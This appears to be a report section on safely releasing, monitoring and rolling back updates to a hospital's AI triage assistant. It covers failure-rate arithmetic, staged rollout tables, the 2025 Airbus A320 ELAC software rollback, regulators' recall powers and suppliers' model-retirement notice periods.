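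If a triage vendor retrained a small emergency detector 59 times and every run reached the required score, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of runs fail, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That would help it decide whether to keep using the retraining method.

The claim applies only to a fixed recipe, and changing the training data makes a new one. Choi and colleagues found that a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs when they adapted it to a related task. Suppliers of foundation models usually change both the data and the procedure between versions, and training a large model dozens of times to count the failures would cost far too much.

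The hospital could keep a simpler record of how past updates turned out. If ten updates in a row were no worse at recognising emergencies, someone with no other information might put the chance that the next will be no worse at 11 in 12, or about 92%. That would give the hospital some basis for the 90% belief in the earlier calculation. The figure would be of little use if the supplier had just changed how it trains its models, which the hospital may not know.

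## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

A new version of the triage assistant that has passed its gate and its comparison with the old version has still not dealt with a real patient. The vendor can first run it without showing patients its answers, then let it answer a small share of patients, then a larger one, while keeping the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. This limits the damage from frequent faults. It does much less about failures that occur once in 10,000 conversations, because too few patients use the new version before the vendor replaces it.

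### Running the new version unseen

In shadow deployment, the vendor sends every patient's messages to both the old and new versions but passes on only the old version's replies. The vendor must first disconnect the new version from the nurse-alert function, or nurses would get alerts from both. The new version can process all of the hospital's 2,740 daily conversations this way, or about 30,000 in 11 days, without putting patients at risk.

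The hidden version can't affect the conversation, but the vendor can check at each turn whether each version would escalate, given the same messages so far. Clinicians then read only the turns where the versions disagree, so they wouldn't see emergencies that both would miss. Real traffic also exposes faults that a stored test suite seldom does, such as slow replies at busy times.

### What a small share of patients can reveal

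The vendor should choose the first patients at random. Staff volunteers would be a poor sample because they probably describe symptoms more clearly than frightened patients do.

A version that fails on average once in 10,000 conversations has to handle about 30,000 for a 95% chance of at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs.

| Share of patients on the new version | Time to reach 30,000 conversations | Conversations in seven weeks | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of occurring in seven weeks |
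|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 years | 1,340 | 1 in 450 |
| 10% | 16 weeks | 13,400 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 50% | 3 weeks | 67,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100% | 11 days | 134,000 | 1 in 45,000 |

Even if the vendor kept the new version at 10% for the full seven weeks, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 74% chance of occurring at least once. At 1%, the chance would be about 13%.

One failure also doesn't show that the new version is worse. Suppose the old version fails on average once in 10,000 conversations, or three times in 30,000. To avoid judging an equally good version to be worse more than 5% of the time, the hospital would have to wait for seven failures in 30,000 conversations. A version that failed twice as often would reach seven only 39% of the time.

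A small first stage reduces the number of patients harmed before the hospital learns of a failure. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong and the hospital takes five days to learn of a failure, a version that everyone uses would fail about 14 more patients in that time, and a version at 10% would fail one or two. A small stage doesn't change the number of conversations before the first failure, which is about 1,000 whether they take nine hours at full release or four days at 10%.

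### Fixed criteria for each stage

Suppose the vendor runs the new version in the background for 11 days, then uses it for 1% of patients for three days, 10% for a week and 50% for another week. The 1% stage covers about 82 conversations, of which one or two describe emergencies, so "no missed emergencies" would be an almost worthless criterion for moving to the next stage. "Every alert reached a nurse" would be a better criterion, because if the assistant raises false alarms in 20% of conversations, about 16 of the 82 would test the alert function.

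The roughly 1,900 conversations in the 10% stage are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within two percentage points either way. The vendor could stop the release if the rate rises by three points, but a limit of one point would stop good versions by chance. The vendor should write its limits down before the first patient sees the new version, so that nobody widens the release just because a week has passed without complaints.

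The whole schedule takes 28 days. If every update followed it, the hospital would always be four weeks behind the supplier, and two versions would be answering patients for 17 of every 49 days. A nurse would need to see on screen which version had handled a case.

### Failures that nobody reports

These figures assume that the hospital learns of every failure. If it learns of only one missed emergency in five, it needs five times as many conversations, or 150,000 for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Collecting that many takes 55 days with every patient on the new version, but the supplier replaces that version after 49 days.

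The hospital could check each day whether patients the assistant told to stay at home had come to its emergency department within 48 hours. This check would miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home. Nurses could also phone a random sample, but 50 calls a day for seven weeks would have only about a 22% chance of finding a failure that rare.

The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before marketing in return for closer monitoring afterward depends on finding these cases. Without linked records, few or no reported problems in the first month is weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

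### The Airbus A320 software of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US investigators' records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The French investigation bureau's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

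Airbus identified a possible cause in the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. In *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert dated 28 November, it told airlines that solar flares could disturb one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions for that computer weren't affected, so airlines had to return to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus estimated the work would take three hours per aircraft.

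EASA made the change compulsory the same day with an emergency directive, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025). An aircraft that still had L104 could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Airbus (2025) estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 needed the work.

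Airlines could act this quickly because L103+ still existed, with a part number and written installation instructions. Airbus explains in its safety magazine that the hardware of newer ELACs looks the same whichever software it runs. Under the alert, mechanics therefore had to check which software was installed both before and after loading L103+.

The L104 update could be reversed before anyone had fully explained the fault. Six months later, Dewi Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, could still only guess at the cause in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). A high-energy particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory, and software can guard against this by storing important values three times and comparing the copies. Daniels suspects that L104 added functions without enough of this protection. Being able to reverse an update before understanding the fault is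 even more useful for AI models, because engineers often can't trace faults in these models.

Finding the problem took much longer than fixing it. Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the incident, and airlines then fixed nearly all the aircraft in about three days. The triage assistant would handle about 79,000 conversations in 29 days.

A cautious first stage would probably not have caught the fault. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) listed L104 about 20 months before the incident. Suppose, for illustration, that such a fault appears once in 3 million flight hours. If 60 aircraft tried the software first, each flying eight hours a day, the airlines would need about 50 years for a 95% chance of seeing it.

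### Who can order a correction

Airlines had to make the A320 change. EASA notes in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, that nobody may operate an aircraft covered by a directive without complying with it, unless an authority agrees to an exception. The FAA skipped its usual public consultation because of the danger and asked for comments afterwards.

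FDA has a comparable power over medical devices. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it. It can then extend the order to require a recall. Companies start most recalls themselves, and they generally have 10 working days to report a correction they made to reduce a health risk.

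Regulators' powers over AI models are newer and vary more between jurisdictions. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can require a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, and the Commission can ask a supplier to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 relies on publication, incident reports and civil penalties, and gives no agency the power to order a supplier to return to an earlier version. No US federal law appears to give an agency that power either.

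A regulator that can stop a product may still be unable to restore the previous version. EASA could order a return to L103+ because Airbus still supported it. FDA could order the triage vendor to withdraw the assistant, but it couldn't make the model's supplier bring back a retired model.

### When rollback fails

OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update within days because it still had the old version. A customer depends on the supplier's retirement schedule, and notice periods vary a good deal:

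- OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, six months later. Customers' fine-tuned versions of the model end on the same day.
- OpenAI gave about three months' notice for two chat models, according to its *Deprecations* page and Make's *OpenAI*, a notice from an automation service. Make warned customers that workflows using those models would stop running on 10 August 2026.
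- Preview models can get as little as two weeks, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a secondary list.

A vendor that updates every seven weeks will usually find the previous version still available. A vendor that stays on an old version until its retirement is at greater risk of having no version to roll back to. With Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice, a vendor that began the 28-day schedule at once would have 32 days left to roll back after completing it, but none if it switched on the last day.

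Another host may keep the model for longer. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to a reply in the forum thread *Clarification needed*. An answer on Microsoft's support site, *Clarification on OAI model expiration date*, gives 5 February 2027 as the expiration date for the same version on Microsoft's service. The vendor would have to test the model on the new host before switching, because the filters around it may differ.

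The old version can also have a known weakness. L104 was a safety upgrade, which Airbus designed to keep more of the aircraft's automatic protections working after certain system failures. Airlines that returned to L103+ presumably lost those improvements. Accepting that loss was reasonable because the fault in L104 could break up the aircraft, but the hospital could face a harder choice. Neither version would be safe if the new triage version missed more strokes and the old one was found to tell patients with overdoses to rest.

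The hospital therefore needs a way to run the service without either version. An airline can ground a dangerous aircraft, but if the hospital closed the chat, some patients would delay seeking care. Nurses could answer instead, but at five minutes per conversation this would take about 228 hours a day, or roughly 30 nurses on full shifts. A cheaper fallback would be a fixed page that lists emergency symptoms and gives a telephone number.

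Even a sound old version may no longer work with the system around it. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 1,000 of the oldest affected aircraft needed their old hardware back as well as the old software, which took longer. Similarly, if the vendor changes the nurse-alert function to require the patient's telephone number, every alert will fail after a rollback because the old model, with its old instructions, doesn't supply one.

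The vendor should therefore store each version with the instructions, filters, settings and tool definitions it passed its tests with, and restore them together. It should keep its own copies of the instructions, because OpenAI is also retiring the feature that stores reusable prompts on its servers on 30 November 2026. The hospital's triage protocol should not be rolled back, because last month's copy could contain medical advice that clinicians have since corrected. The old model has to work with the current protocol, so the vendor needs to rerun the permanent test set on that combination whenever the protocol changes.

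Leaving 5% of patients on the old version for the first few weeks after full release would keep that version in working order. Comparing the two versions would also show whether a rise in false alarms comes from the new one or from something that would affect both, such as a flu outbreak.

### Decisions to fix before release

A rule to roll back after any critical failure wouldn't work in service. A version that misses 40 emergencies a year has a 70% chance of missing at least one in its first 11 days of full use, so the hospital would keep returning to an earlier version that may be no better. After a failure, the vendor should instead run the same conversation many times on both versions. If only the new one keeps failing, the hospital has a good reason to roll back.

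The hospital and the vendor could agree on limits like these, which are invented:

| Signal | Who can act | Action and time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated emergency doesn't reach a nurse | Monitoring software | Return to the old version within 5 minutes |
| The new version repeats a critical failure that the old one doesn't | The senior nurse on duty | Return to the old version within an hour of the result |
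| Seven critical failures in the first 30,000 conversations | The hospital's head of clinical safety | Return to the old version the same day |
| False alarms rise by three points over a week | The vendor's release manager | Stop widening the release by the next working day |

The hospital receives about 2.3 emergencies an hour. If an update silently breaks the alerts, a delay until the next morning could mean more than 20 missed emergencies, so software should respond to signs of this failure without waiting for a person. The vendor can test the alerts by sending a simulated patient through the live system every ten minutes, labelled so that nurses don't try to call back.

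The nurse on duty should be able to stop the new version without the vendor's agreement, because the vendor has a commercial reason to wait for more evidence. Putting the version back into use should be harder, and should require a written explanation of what changed, a new pass on the permanent tests, and approval from someone who wasn't responsible for the release.

Staff also need to rehearse the rollback before each release to check that they can meet the time limits. Changing the model's name in a settings file may take a minute, but the nurse on the night shift may first have to find out who has the password.
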